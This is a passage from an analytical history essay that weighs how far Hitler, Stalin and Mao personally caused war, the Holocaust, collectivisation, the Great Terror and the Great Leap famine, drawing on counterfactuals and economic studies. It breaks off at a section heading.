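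Many of Hitler's individual acts were dispensable in Greenstein's terms, but Hitler himself was indispensable. If he had not issued a particular order, an eager official would often have acted anyway. But officials working towards a different leader would have competed to please him in other ways. Hitler's dependence on so many people strengthened his influence, because thousands of them were guessing what he wanted and doing more than he had asked. Tolstoy, by contrast, thought that this kind of dependence deprives a command of its force.

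The term "weak dictator" is also misleading because Hitler could stop policies already under way. In August 1941, after public protests, he halted the gassing of disabled patients, which had killed more than 70,000 people. Doctors later resumed the killing by quieter means.

The men Hitler enabled had aims of their own, some of them older than his rule. Eugenicists had long wanted to prevent people with supposed hereditary defects from having children. Weeks before Hitler took power, the German Doctors' Association proposed a law to allow voluntary sterilisation. In July 1933 his government made sterilisation compulsory for such people. Many doctors already wanted a sterilisation law, but they had assumed it would require consent. The change is evidence of what a Nazi government did differently, but not necessarily of Hitler's own influence, because another Nazi chancellor might have done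 the same.

### Whether another German leader would have gone to war

Mueller (2018), in *A Determined Man*, argues that Hitler alone caused the European war. In his view, such a war required a German leader who wanted land that other great powers would defend and who was willing and able to fight for it, and only Hitler met these conditions.

There is strong evidence that the generals, who had urged war on reluctant civilians in 1914, held back in 1938 and 1939 because they expected another long war and another defeat. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's General Staff, resigned in August 1938 over Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia. The public was just as afraid. During the crisis that autumn Hitler had a motorised division driven through Berlin, and the American journalist William Shirer saw people duck into the subway to avoid watching it.

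Hitler's closest colleagues wanted different things as well. According to Mueller, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, wanted Germany to dominate its neighbours indirectly and acquire colonies overseas. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Britain.

Hitler's conduct suggests that he wanted expansion for its own sake. He played down his eastern ambitions as he approached power, and in late 1938 he said that circumstances had forced him "to talk almost exclusively of peace for decades". A politician who hides a policy because it would lose him support, then pursues it once he no longer needs to hide it, probably believes in it. Mueller also quotes Hitler telling his generals in 1939 that everything depended on him, but this is weaker evidence because the claim flattered him.

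One objection to Mueller is that Germans who feared losing a war could still want what it would win. Many Germans outside the Nazi party wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 settlement that had given territory to Poland and left about three million German speakers in Czechoslovakia. *A Questionable Counterfactual* (The Counterfactual History Review, 2014) discusses an interview in which Horst Möller, a former head of the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, partly attributed the war to the treaty's treatment of such minorities. Beck himself thought that Czechoslovakia as it stood was intolerable for Germany, but he objected to the timing and risk of war.

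Even Turner grants that the military regime he imagines in Hitler's place would have fought Poland over the eastern border. He expected that war to be short, but the reviewer of his book replied that success would have made the regime want more. Britain promised to defend Poland in March 1939, soon after Hitler had broken his word and occupied Prague. A more cautious government that had not occupied Prague might have fought only Poland, or got what it wanted by threats.

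Under other leaders, Germany therefore seems quite likely to have fought Poland at some point, but unlikely to have fought Britain and France in 1939. Mueller goes further, writing that without Hitler, Europe would probably have had a century free of continental war by 2018. There is little evidence for this claim, which assumes that neither Stalin's ambitions nor other people's decisions over eighty more years would have led to such a war.

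The invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 depended on Hitler even more. Neither Göring nor Ribbentrop favoured conquest in the east, and Germany was receiving Soviet grain and oil under the pact Ribbentrop had signed in 1939. The main evidence against this view is that army planners began studying an eastern campaign in the summer of 1940, before Hitler had formally announced one. By then many officers had lost their caution because of the quick defeat of France, which Hitler had insisted on attacking against their advice.

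### "No Hitler, no Holocaust"

*No Hitler, no Holocaust*, a 1984 article by Milton Himmelfarb in the magazine *Commentary*, argues that antisemitism was necessary for the Holocaust but not sufficient, and that the Holocaust also required a Hitler, according to a library's abstract. Rosenfeld says that countless scholars have since made the same point.

Some historians are more certain than the evidence allows about what would have happened without Hitler. Ullrich expected anti-Jewish laws even without Hitler but called the Holocaust "unimaginable" without him. Timothy Ryback, in a passage quoted in The Counterfactual History Review's *More History Without Hitler* (2014), said he was certain that no other political leader of the time would have pursued a racial programme with such ferocity. Nobody can be certain of that, and a historian's inability to imagine the Holocaust without Hitler is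 not evidence that it required him.

Saul Friedländer makes a better argument. He distinguishes ordinary antisemitism from a "redemptive" kind, the belief that Germany could be saved only by a struggle to the death with the Jews. Hitler and a hard core of the Nazi Party held this belief. Friedländer found that most Germans accepted segregation but shied away from widespread violence, and that many ignored the propaganda for years. Peasants kept trading with Jewish cattle dealers, and in 1935 uniformed servicemen were staying at Jewish guesthouses in some Baltic resorts.

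That hard core is the difficulty for Himmelfarb's claim, because a successor to Hitler could have come from it. Historians who stress initiative from below can point to many men who thought of murder without Hitler's prompting. In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer on Greiser's staff, wrote to Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations, suggesting that it might be humane to use some quick method to kill Jews who could not work. Greiser later asked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to approve the killing of 100,000 Jews in his territory.

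But both men were asking somebody above them. Several local officials started massacres, but murdering about six million people across a continent required trains, camps, soldiers and the cooperation of allied governments. Any of these could have become an obstacle if the head of state had objected or not cared. The initiatives from below show that Nazi Germany had many willing killers, but not that another leader would have let them go so far.

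### Thirteen minutes

Testing how much Hitler mattered requires imagining a small change to the facts, such as his early death, which Georg Elser almost caused. Elser, a carpenter, decided in 1938 to kill Hitler, Göring and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. He hoped to prevent a war, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Georg Elser and the Assassination Attempt of November 8, 1939*. Hitler spoke every 8 November in a Munich beer hall, which Elser found unguarded. He spent weeks hollowing out a pillar behind the platform to hide a bomb with a timer.

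The war had begun by the time the bomb was ready. On the night of the attack, Hitler finished his speech early to catch a train to Berlin. The historian Alan Steinweis describes how the bomb went off at 9.20 pm, thirteen minutes after Hitler had left the podium, and brought the ceiling down on the spot where he had stood. It killed eight people. Jones and Olken's comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts relies on this kind of luck.

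| Matter | Position on the evening of 8 November 1939 |
|---|---|
| Poland | Germany and the Soviet Union had conquered and divided it |
| Western Europe | Hitler had secretly ordered an attack to begin within days |
| Soviet Union | At peace with Germany under the pact of August 1939 |
| Disabled patients | Hitler had signed a note authorising doctors to kill them |
| Jews | German units had shot thousands in Poland, but historians know of no order to kill all the Jews of Europe |

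If Hitler had spoken for another quarter of an hour, Göring would probably have succeeded him. Hitler had named Göring his heir that September, and Taylor, writing for a military history magazine, says that illness kept Göring away from the beer hall. But Goebbels and Himmler were there, and the bomb might have killed them too. A scenario in which Himmler also dies cannot isolate Hitler's effect, so it is cleaner to suppose that only Hitler dies.

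Göring might well have sought peace. In August 1939 he had tried to reach a settlement with Britain through a Swedish businessman. Within a week of the bomb, an Australian newspaper quoted a French journalist who speculated that Göring would have formed a temporary government. The Counterfactual History Review's *From the Archives* (2015) compares this with Gavriel Rosenfeld's scenario, written about 75 years later, in which Göring takes Germany out of the war, which interrupts the Holocaust.

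Peace would also have required a British government willing to accept it. In October the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had rejected an offer from Hitler that left Poland in German hands, and Göring was unlikely to give Poland back. John Robson's *It happened today* (2015), a post on a personal blog, suggests that Germans might have rallied round a Nazi successor who fought on just as ruthlessly but with less daring. That would still have made a large difference, because army leaders were arguing against the western offensive that autumn, and Göring had less power than Hitler to overrule them. Kershaw notes that the regime had no working procedure for replacing its leader. A new leader would have needed the army's support.

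It is harder to say what Göring would have done to the Jews. After the pogrom of November 1938 he fined Germany's Jews a billion marks, and in July 1941 he signed the letter instructing Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, to prepare a "total solution" of the Jewish question. He clearly had no scruples, but both times he was trying to do what Hitler wanted, so these acts are poor evidence of what he would have done as Führer himself. His search for a deal with Britain is better evidence of his own aims, because it went against Hitler's wishes.

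Lebow's warning about long chains of steps also applies to the Holocaust. Suppose that under Göring there was an even chance of a long war in the west, then a one in three chance of an attack on the Soviet Union, and then a one in three chance that he would approve the murder of every Jew within reach. All three would then happen about 6 percent of the time. These figures are guesses, but even at 80 percent per step, the full sequence would happen only about half the time. Hitler pushed for every step, so it is reasonable to think that the Holocaust would have been much less likely without him, though nobody can say what would have happened instead.

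A Göring government could have killed a great many Polish Jews through hunger, disease and shootings even if it never attacked the Soviet Union. Nearly two million were already under German rule in November 1939, and the SS was driving many of them from their homes.

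## Stalin, collectivisation and the Great Terror

Joseph Stalin's government forced Soviet peasants into collective farms from 1929, which led to a famine, and in 1937–38 it shot hundreds of thousands of its own citizens in the Great Terror. Most Bolsheviks wanted collective farms eventually, so the dispute over his personal role in collectivisation is about whether another leader would have imposed them by force on the whole country. Historians of the Terror have mainly argued about whether Stalin directed it or other people pushed him into it.

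### The grain crisis of 1927–28

Private farming had survived since 1921 under Lenin's New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell their surplus grain. The government bought much of this grain to feed the towns and pay for foreign machinery. By January 1928 the government had bought about 30 percent less than at the same point a year earlier. The harvest was slightly smaller, but peasants also had little reason to sell. The government had cut the price it paid, private traders offered more, and the shops had few factory goods to buy. Britain had broken off relations in May 1927, and rumours of war gave people another reason to keep food at home.

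Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, wanted to pay more for grain, make more consumer goods and, if necessary, import food. He accepted that heavy industry would grow more slowly, and he expected peasants to join cooperatives by choice over many years. Aleksei Rykov, the prime minister, and Mikhail Tomsky, the head of the trade unions, agreed with him.

Stalin went to Siberia in January 1928 for about three weeks. He told local officials to use a law against speculation to prosecute peasants who held back grain, and to confiscate the grain. In Novosibirsk he said that the lasting solution was collective farms in every region. Bukharin and Rykov had also supported emergency seizures that month, but only as a temporary measure. In July, Stalin told the party's Central Committee that peasants had to pay "something like a tribute" for industry. By the end of 1929 he had forced Bukharin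 out of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and announced that the state would liquidate the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants, as a class.

Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin describes the results of collectivisation in an essay for The New York Review of Books. At least five million people lost their homes as alleged kulaks. Peasants slaughtered animals rather than hand them over, and cattle numbers fell from 70 million to 38 million and horse numbers from 35 million to 17 million. Between five and seven million people died in the famine.

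### Whether collectivisation needed Stalin

Kotkin argues that if Stalin had died, the likelihood of forced wholesale collectivisation would have been "near zero". Stalin had risky surgery for appendicitis in 1921, and in 1928 he had a single bodyguard while several colleagues were discussing how to remove him. The Counterfactual History Review's *The Collectivization Counterfactual* (2014) accused Kotkin of exploiting a fashion for "what if?" thinking, while The American Scholar's *Persecution Complex* found his argument persuasive.

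Imagining Stalin's death in 1928 is a better test of his influence than imagining his absence from 1921. He became the party's general secretary only in 1922, so in the earlier case somebody else would have built up the party machine. If he had died in 1928, his successor would have led the same party and faced the same grain crisis.

Kotkin was answering E. H. Carr, who thought Stalin illustrated the view that "circumstances make the man, not the man the circumstances". The economist Alec Nove argued this more carefully in *Was Stalin Really Necessary?* (1964). He thought that once the Bolsheviks had decided to rule a peasant country alone and industrialise it quickly, they would have had to coerce the peasants, though not to Stalin's extremes. The party believed that private farming bred capitalism, expected a war, and needed grain to pay for factories. These pressures would have remained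 if Stalin had died.

Kotkin replies that market economies had industrialised peasant countries quickly, and that Mussolini's dictatorship left private business largely alone. But nobody like Mussolini was in line to lead the Soviet Union, and Kotkin concedes that almost every leading Bolshevik saw the market as an evil.

Kotkin's argument about ability is stronger. Trotsky disliked the NEP as much as Stalin did, but Kotkin thinks Trotsky could not have built a large enough faction or managed the administration. On this account, Stalin differed from Trotsky more in skill and resolve than in aims.

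Stalin's resolve to collectivise agriculture is clearest in 1930. That March, with peasants rebelling in many regions, he blamed local officials for going too far and let people leave the collective farms. By the summer, the share of households in them had fallen from more than half to less than a quarter. He could have abandoned the drive then and left others with the blame, but he resumed it within months. Kotkin says he kept going even when senior officials told him to his face that it was becoming a catastrophe.

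Even so, "near zero" is too confident, because one of Stalin's allies might have succeeded him. Suppose Stalin had died in 1928, leaving a 60 percent chance of a government under Rykov and Bukharin and a 40 percent chance of one under a Stalin ally such as Vyacheslav Molotov. If the chance of forcing collectivisation through was 5 percent under Rykov and Bukharin and 30 percent under the ally, the overall chance would be 15 percent (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3). These figures are guesses, but they imply that Stalin had a very large effect, even if some possible successors were more willing than Bukharin to force collectivisation.

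### Whether industry needed collective farms

Moving peasants into factories could make the country richer. In 1928, agriculture employed 87 percent of Soviet workers but produced only 48 percent of national income. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, calculate that if productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving 10 percent of the workforce out of farming would have raised national income by 34 percent. These workers would have added about 40 percent to national income in their new jobs (10 × 0.52 ÷ 0.13), while the loss of their farm output would have reduced it by about 6 percent (10 × 0.48 ÷ 0.87).

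Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski tested whether Russia's industrialisation required Stalin's methods in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017). They compared Russia in 1885–1913 with the Soviet Union in 1928–40 using "wedges", which measure how far an economy is from a market without obstacles. If a worker would add goods worth 100 roubles in a factory but only 50 on a farm, yet stays on the farm, the difference reveals an obstacle to moving. Economists can estimate such gaps in a planned economy too, because the method needs only the quantities of goods, labour and capital.

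The main obstacle to industrialisation under the tsars was monopoly power in industry, and most of the Soviet shift to industry came from reducing that power. But Soviet productivity fell below the tsarist trend, by about 10 percent in farming and 7 percent in manufacturing. The gains and losses roughly offset each other, so the economy in 1940 was about where the tsarist trend would have taken it.

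The four economists also considered other paths in a 2013 working paper. Their result for the NEP depends on the growth of total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Alternative to Stalin's policy | Result compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Tsarist trends continue | Similar income per head, but people consume more |
| Japan's obstacles and productivity between the wars | Much higher income |
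| NEP with productivity growing 0.5 percent a year (the tsarist rate) | Higher income at first, but Stalin's economy catches up and may overtake it by the late 1930s |
| NEP with productivity growing 2 percent a year (the Japanese rate) | Much higher income |

Growth of 0.5 percent a year adds only 6 percent to output from the same inputs over 12 years, while 2 percent a year adds 27 percent, and nobody knows which rate the NEP would have achieved. In an article reprinted by the economics blog Antidismal (2014), the four economists answered Nove's question with a "definite 'no'". That answer is too strong if the question is only about output, but it is fair if the question includes how well people lived, since even the slow version of the NEP gave them higher welfare.

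Zhuravskaya and her co-authors report that Robert Allen, who viewed Soviet growth more favourably, also found that the NEP without collectivisation would probably have done better. Allen's agreement is useful because Guriev is an author of both the survey and the study. The survey also describes work by Ivan Korolev, who used other countries' growth to estimate Russia's path without the 1917 revolution. His results generally put Russia in the 1930s below the level the Soviet Union reached, though they vary with the method and concern a different counterfactual.

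One objection is that income figures do not measure military strength. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* calls the new heavy industry at Magnitogorsk, far from the western border, a "priceless asset" in the Second World War. This is a good reason to have built steelworks in the Urals, but it does little to justify collectivising farms. Kotkin judges that collectivisation contributed nothing on net to Soviet industrial growth, because the state took more grain from smaller harvests.

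These studies undermine the claim that the Soviet Union had to collectivise to industrialise. They are weaker evidence about what another Bolshevik would have done in Stalin's place, because leaders in 1928 acted on what they believed, and many believed that industry depended on extracting resources from the peasants.

### Famine deaths in Ukraine

Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes research by Natalya Naumenko (2021), who found that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest. Among Ukrainian districts with similar soil, climate and past yields, those with more collective farms lost more people in 1933. Both findings count against the explanation that collectivisation merely coincided with bad weather, which would make Stalin less responsible for the famine.

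Historians also disagree about whether the government treated Ukrainians worse than other peasants. In *Just like that*, Fitzpatrick (2018) writes that Kotkin thinks the famine was Soviet rather than Ukrainian, and that Stalin wanted as much food as he could get and was not trying to exterminate a people. Up to 1.4 million of Kazakhstan's 6.5 million people died (about 22 percent), compared with 3.5 million of Ukraine's 33 million (about 11 percent).

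Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, compared regions across the Soviet Union. Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. Death rates in 1933 rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a region's population, even outside Ukraine, and had no relation to how much food a region could produce. The state also planned to take more grain and leave less where more Ukrainians lived. In the working-paper version, Markevich and colleagues estimate that bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine, and that about half of the total effect came from centrally planned seizures of food.

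The fact that deaths followed ethnicity across the republic's borders is strong evidence that policy fell harder on Ukrainians, because weather or poor soil alone would not produce that pattern. The 92 percent estimate is less certain, since it depends on how many Ukrainians would have died if officials had treated them like their neighbours. Unequal treatment also does not prove an intention to exterminate. Qian (2024) reports in *The Causes of High Famine Mortality in Ukraine, 1932-33* that mortality was higher where peasants had resisted more, especially in regions with many Ukrainians. Stalin may have been punishing resistance, which he saw as national as well as economic. In August 1932 he warned his deputy Lazar Kaganovich in a private letter that Moscow could lose Ukraine.

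Qian also found that local officials' loyalty to the regime was more strongly linked to deaths and food seizures where more Ukrainians lived. This partly fits Tolstoy's argument about commands, since the harm depended on the people who carried out the orders. But Moscow made the seizure plans, which already took more from regions with many Ukrainians.

### The machinery of the Terror

Fitzpatrick says that, in Kotkin's account, the near failure of collectivisation led many communists to doubt the policy, and Stalin assumed they did. Collectivisation also left the police with files on huge numbers of former kulaks, who were the main targets when the Terror widened in 1937.

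The NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry and political police, ran the largest operation under its Order No. 00447. In Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, the Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk sets out the procedure:

- In early July 1937 the Politburo told the regions to propose numbers of people to arrest and execute, using NKVD files.
- Moscow reviewed and corrected the figures, and the Politburo approved the order on 31 July.
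- The order called for about 270,000 arrests. The NKVD was to shoot 76,000 of these people and send the rest to labour camps.
- Each region received its own limits, which it could exceed only with Moscow's consent.

Panels of three officials sentenced people in their absence, usually based on confessions the police had extracted under torture. Regional officials asked for higher limits, and Moscow granted many requests. In August 1937 the NKVD chief in Omsk asked permission to shoot 8,000 people, and Stalin wrote his approval on the telegram. The historians Marc Junge and Rolf Binner count about 387,000 death sentences under the order, five times the original plan. Parallel operations against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other national groups led to about 247,000 more.

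The NKVD sent Stalin lists of senior officials with proposed sentences, usually death. Historians know of 383 lists from 1937–38, with about 44,000 names. Stalin signed more than 350 of them, and Molotov signed slightly more. Several other Politburo members signed too.

Khlevniuk gives 1.7 million arrests between October 1936 and November 1938, and 740,000 death sentences, or more than 900 a day. His figure for death sentences is about 8.5 percent above the official one, and he does not consider it final.

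On 17 November 1938 Stalin and Molotov signed a decree that abolished the panels and banned mass arrests. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, lost his post that month and was executed in 1940. Official police records show about 329,000 death sentences for political crimes in 1938 and about 2,600 in 1939.

### Whether Stalin was pushed

The American historian J. Arch Getty argued that Stalin's dictatorship was weak, much as Hans Mommsen argued about Hitler's. In Khlevniuk's summary of Getty's account, Stalin planned free elections with several candidates in 1937, partly to weaken regional party secretaries who had gained too much power. The secretaries feared losing, so they made him drop the idea and approve mass operations against their potential opponents. Getty accepts that only Stalin could have issued the order, but thinks he did so under pressure.

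Getty's best evidence comes from Western Siberia. The regional secretary, Robert Eikhe, requested an operation, and the Politburo approved executions there on 28 June 1937, days before the national plan. But Khlevniuk traces Eikhe's request back to Moscow. On 2 June, Yezhov's deputy had told the head of the Siberian NKVD to pursue supposed underground rebels, adding that Yezhov thought the matter very important. The Siberian NKVD then fabricated a conspiracy, and Yezhov passed the material to Stalin.

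The secretaries also had little power to force Stalin to do anything. Of 58 heads of republics and regions, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937, 11 more lost theirs that month, and almost all the rest had gone by the end of the year. Most were then arrested and shot. Getty presents Anton Vainov, the secretary in Yaroslavl, as the patron of a strong local network. Stalin mildly criticised him in March, and Vainov had lost his job by May and was under arrest in June.

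Other historians have looked for pressure from ordinary people who denounced neighbours and colleagues. Khlevniuk reports that denunciations appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of the cases studied in the Tomsk police archive. When Yezhov asked the regions to report conspiracies that workers or farmers had exposed, officials in Omsk replied that they had none.

Khlevniuk is partisan and calls his opponents a "historiographic sect", but how quickly the killing stopped supports his argument. If frightened party secretaries or mass denunciations had driven the Terror, an order from Moscow would probably have slowed it only gradually. Instead, death sentences fell by more than 99 percent within a year.

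The enthusiasm of regional officials still increased the number of deaths. Khlevniuk says that officials tried to match Stalin's mood, which everyone knew. This resembles Kershaw's account of Germans working towards Hitler. But Stalin kept tighter control than Hitler, because his officials needed written permission to exceed their limits.

Stalin's motive for the Terror was probably fear of a "fifth column", meaning enemies at home who would help an invader. Getty objected that nothing threatening happened abroad around July 1937 and that Order 00447 does not mention war. Khlevniuk answers that Japan attacked China that month, Spain was in civil war, and Stalin told his military council in June that plotters wanted to make "a second Spain" of the Soviet Union. Fear of a fifth column also explains the operations against Poles and Germans much better than fear of elections does.

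### What another Bolshevik would probably have done

The fear of invasion was widespread, and the Bolsheviks had been imprisoning and shooting opponents since 1918, when Lenin led them. Another successor to Lenin with that background would have done some of what Stalin did.

| What Stalin's government did | Under another Bolshevik leader | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seized grain in early 1928 | Very likely | Bukharin and Rykov supported it |
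| Built up heavy industry under state control | Very likely | The factions disagreed mainly about speed and who should pay |
| Forced almost all peasants into collective farms | Unlikely, though possible under a Stalin ally | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky opposed it, and peasant revolts gave other leaders reason to stop |
| Imprisoned former kulaks, priests and party critics | Likely | The party had long used arrest and exile against them |
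| Ordered mass executions by quota in peacetime | Very unlikely | The plan came from Stalin and Yezhov, whom Stalin had appointed |
| Killed most of the party's leaders | Extremely unlikely | The likely successors were themselves among the targets |

Molotov's record complicates the last two judgements. He signed the execution lists alongside Stalin, and in old age he still defended the Terror as having removed a fifth column before the war, so he might have carried out a purge of his own. But his defence of the Terror does not show that he would have started it, and he was among the men who began releasing prisoners within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953.

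### Other communist governments

If communist doctrine alone produced collectivisation and mass purges, other communist governments should have carried them out too. Many did, but most were not free to choose. From 1948 Stalin pressed the governments of Eastern Europe to collectivise, so their decisions are weak evidence of what their leaders would have done on their own.

Yugoslavia is the most useful case because Stalin expelled it from the communist bloc in June 1948. Its leader, Tito, still began a collectivisation drive in 1949. This supports Carr and Nove, although Tito may have wanted to prove he was a better communist than Stalin had claimed. After peasant resistance and falling harvests, he let peasants leave the collective farms in 1953. Poland did much the same in 1956, once Soviet pressure had eased, and private farmers held most of its land until the end of communist rule. Hungary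 completed collectivisation around 1961 using heavy pressure, but without famine. China collectivised in the 1950s under Mao.

These cases suggest that a Soviet Union without Stalin might well have tried collectivisation at some point, perhaps with more force than Bukharin wanted, but that many communist leaders would have retreated when it failed. Stalin's persistence after March 1930 therefore looks more unusual than his original aim.

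Purges followed a similar pattern. Soviet advisers helped to prepare the trials of László Rajk in Hungary in 1949 and Rudolf Slánský in Czechoslovakia in 1952, both of which ended in executions. Poland's communists resisted putting their former leader, Władysław Gomułka, on trial, and he returned to power in 1956. None of these governments killed its own citizens on anything like the scale of the Soviet purges of 1937–38, even while Stalin was urging them to find traitors.

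Outside Eastern Europe, Stalin's methods were less exceptional. In 1951 Mao set a guideline of about one execution per thousand people for a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries", and officials killed roughly 700,000. In Cambodia, Pol Pot's government killed or starved well over a million people between 1975 and 1979 and tortured and executed many of its own party officials, without Soviet pressure. Communist one-party rule thus gave leaders the means to kill on this scale, but most of them did not do so.

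## Mao, the Great Leap famine and the Cultural Revolution

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The famine that followed killed at least 16.5 million people. In 1966 he started the Cultural Revolution, an attack on his own party in which more than a million people died. Several of his colleagues shared responsibility for the Great Leap Forward and the famine, but most of them were targets or bystanders in the Cultural Revolution.

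### From the communes to the famine

In August 1958 the party leadership adopted Mao's proposal to merge collective farms into people's communes, most of which had several thousand households. Peasants could no longer store their own grain and had to eat in communal canteens. Officials took millions of them off the land to smelt steel and dig canals. Those who stayed in the fields earned nothing extra for working harder.

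Local officials, under pressure to show results, reported impossible harvests. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. Each year it made villages hand over a quota of grain based on the harvest it expected. This grain fed the cities, paid for foreign machinery and built up reserves. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that in 19 provinces the harvest fell from 142 million tonnes in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, while the state's share rose from 19 to 24 percent. The state therefore took two or three million tonnes more from a harvest that was 19 million tonnes smaller.

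Bad weather and the loss of farm workers to industry contributed to the poor harvest. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government did not respond systematically until the summer. In 1961 it ended the famine by importing grain and sending large amounts to the countryside, using up reserves of 30 million tonnes. Those reserves could have fed nearly 160 million people for a year on 1,871 calories a day, at the rate of 3,587 calories per kilogram that Meng and colleagues use. Officials may have exaggerated the stocks as they did the harvests, but if even half the grain existed in early 1960, releasing it then could have saved millions of people.

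### Lushan, July 1959

Mao had begun to correct the Leap before anyone openly attacked it. He knew the danger of taking too much grain, since in 1957 he had warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of doing so. In February 1959 he demanded that the communes return some control to lower levels. Local officials resisted, according to *The Great Famine*, a chapter on the historian Bevin Alexander's website. Li Rui recalls in *No Dissent* that one of Mao's secretaries expected the leadership to curb the radical policies when it met that July at Lushan, a mountain resort.

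Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, then wrote Mao a letter describing the Leap's shortcomings. Mao circulated it among the leaders and replied on 23 July. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* he accepted "the main responsibility" for 1958 and 1959. He admitted that his target of 10.7 million tonnes of steel had sent ninety million people into a "great catastrophe", and said that he had proposed the communes but not invented them. But he treated shortages of goods such as vegetables, soap and hair-grips as brief. He told his colleagues to contradict him if they disagreed. He also said that if the army would not follow him, he would go to the countryside and raise another.

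Because Mao's critic was the defence minister, that was a threat, and it forced everyone present to choose between Peng and Mao. They chose Mao. Teiwes and Sun write in *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959* that Mao had at first seemed ready to make significant changes, and that party unity returned "completely on Mao's terms". Peng and his allies lost their posts, and the party punished more than three million members and officials in a campaign against "right opportunists". Few officials would have risked their careers by reporting a food shortage that winter.

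Most of the deaths came after this meeting. By official death rates, which are too low but probably show the timing correctly, about two-thirds of the extra deaths of 1959–61 happened in 1960. If Mao had died of a stroke in June 1959, Liu Shaoqi, who had just become head of state, would probably have succeeded him. A retreat was already under way, and the autumn's grain had not yet been collected. This hypothetical changes the facts less than one in which Mao dies in 1957, and it gives a stronger result because Liu would only have had to continue a correction that Mao had started.

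Liu might not have moved fast enough. He had promoted the Leap himself, and many leaders did not believe that harvests were falling. Meng and colleagues name Peng as the only senior leader known to have warned of famine. But Peng would not have wounded Liu's pride, and without Lushan other officials would have felt safer reporting bad news.

### Quotas that could not adjust

Meng and colleagues asked why people starved when the countryside as a whole had enough food. On average, the rural population kept 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest. That is more than the 1,871 they estimate is needed for heavy work and healthy children, and nearly three times the 804 needed for survival. Some places must therefore have had far less than others.

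Officials had falsified the harvest figures, so the researchers estimated each province's harvest from weather, soil, land and rural population. Death rates rose most in the provinces that grew the most grain per head, whereas in most famines the areas with the poorest land suffer most. The 1990 census showed the same pattern across counties, with fewer survivors born in the famine years where conditions for growing grain were better.

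The paper's explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and tried to take everything above what the peasants needed. In the paper's example, which uses invented figures, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
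| Fixed quota | gives up 106 | gives up 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a year 20 percent worse | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in that year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country still grows 336 tonnes and needs 300, but the most productive region starves. This mechanism accounts for an estimated 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

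In this account, the famine could have happened without anyone being cruel, and equally rigid quotas under another chairman would have starved the same provinces after an equally bad harvest. But the government chose the size of the quotas. After the famine it kept the rigid system and cut its share of the national harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965, and China had no more famines. Mao also caused some of the rigidity. He cut the meetings of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the handful of men who made nearly all decisions on grain, from twice a week to six times a year. The purge of 1957, which followed his invitation to criticise the party, had removed many of the statisticians who could have corrected the forecasts.

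Meng and colleagues also measured how zealously each province pursued the Leap, for example by its steel output and its use of canteens. Zeal explained almost none of the differences in deaths between provinces. The politics of the Leap could still have caused deaths, because comparing provinces can't show the effect of what they all shared, such as Mao's leadership and the pressure that followed Lushan. The study of Hitler's speeches has the same limitation.

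### Ambitious officials

Officials' career ambitions are another possible reason for the excessive quotas. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by their leaders' rank in the party's Central Committee. Alternate members could hope to become full members, but full members had little chance of further promotion because the Politburo had only about 20 seats, most of them held by founders of the party and veterans of its guerrilla wars (passage reprinted in Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Alternate members therefore had more to gain from showing zeal. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had about 3 percent more excess procurement and 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They attributed nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate to rank.

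These estimates are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The underlying idea may still be right. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, much as close-election studies compare narrow winners and losers. The procurement gap between these leaders was three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so very few leaders were near the line, and Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao disputed the original finding in 2014.

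If officials' ambition did raise the quotas, some people died because those officials went beyond what Beijing required. Mao still influenced which behaviour earned promotion. Kung suggests that Mao promoted some low-ranking radicals just before the Leap to spur on others, which resembles Kershaw's account of Germans working towards Hitler.

Local leaders clearly had some freedom. The historian Cao Shuji estimated that famine killed about 18 percent of the population of Anhui, whose party secretary Zeng Xisheng strongly supported the Leap, and about 1 percent in neighbouring Jiangxi. Soil and quotas also differed, but the gap is wide enough that provincial leaders may also have affected the death toll.

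### Counting the dead

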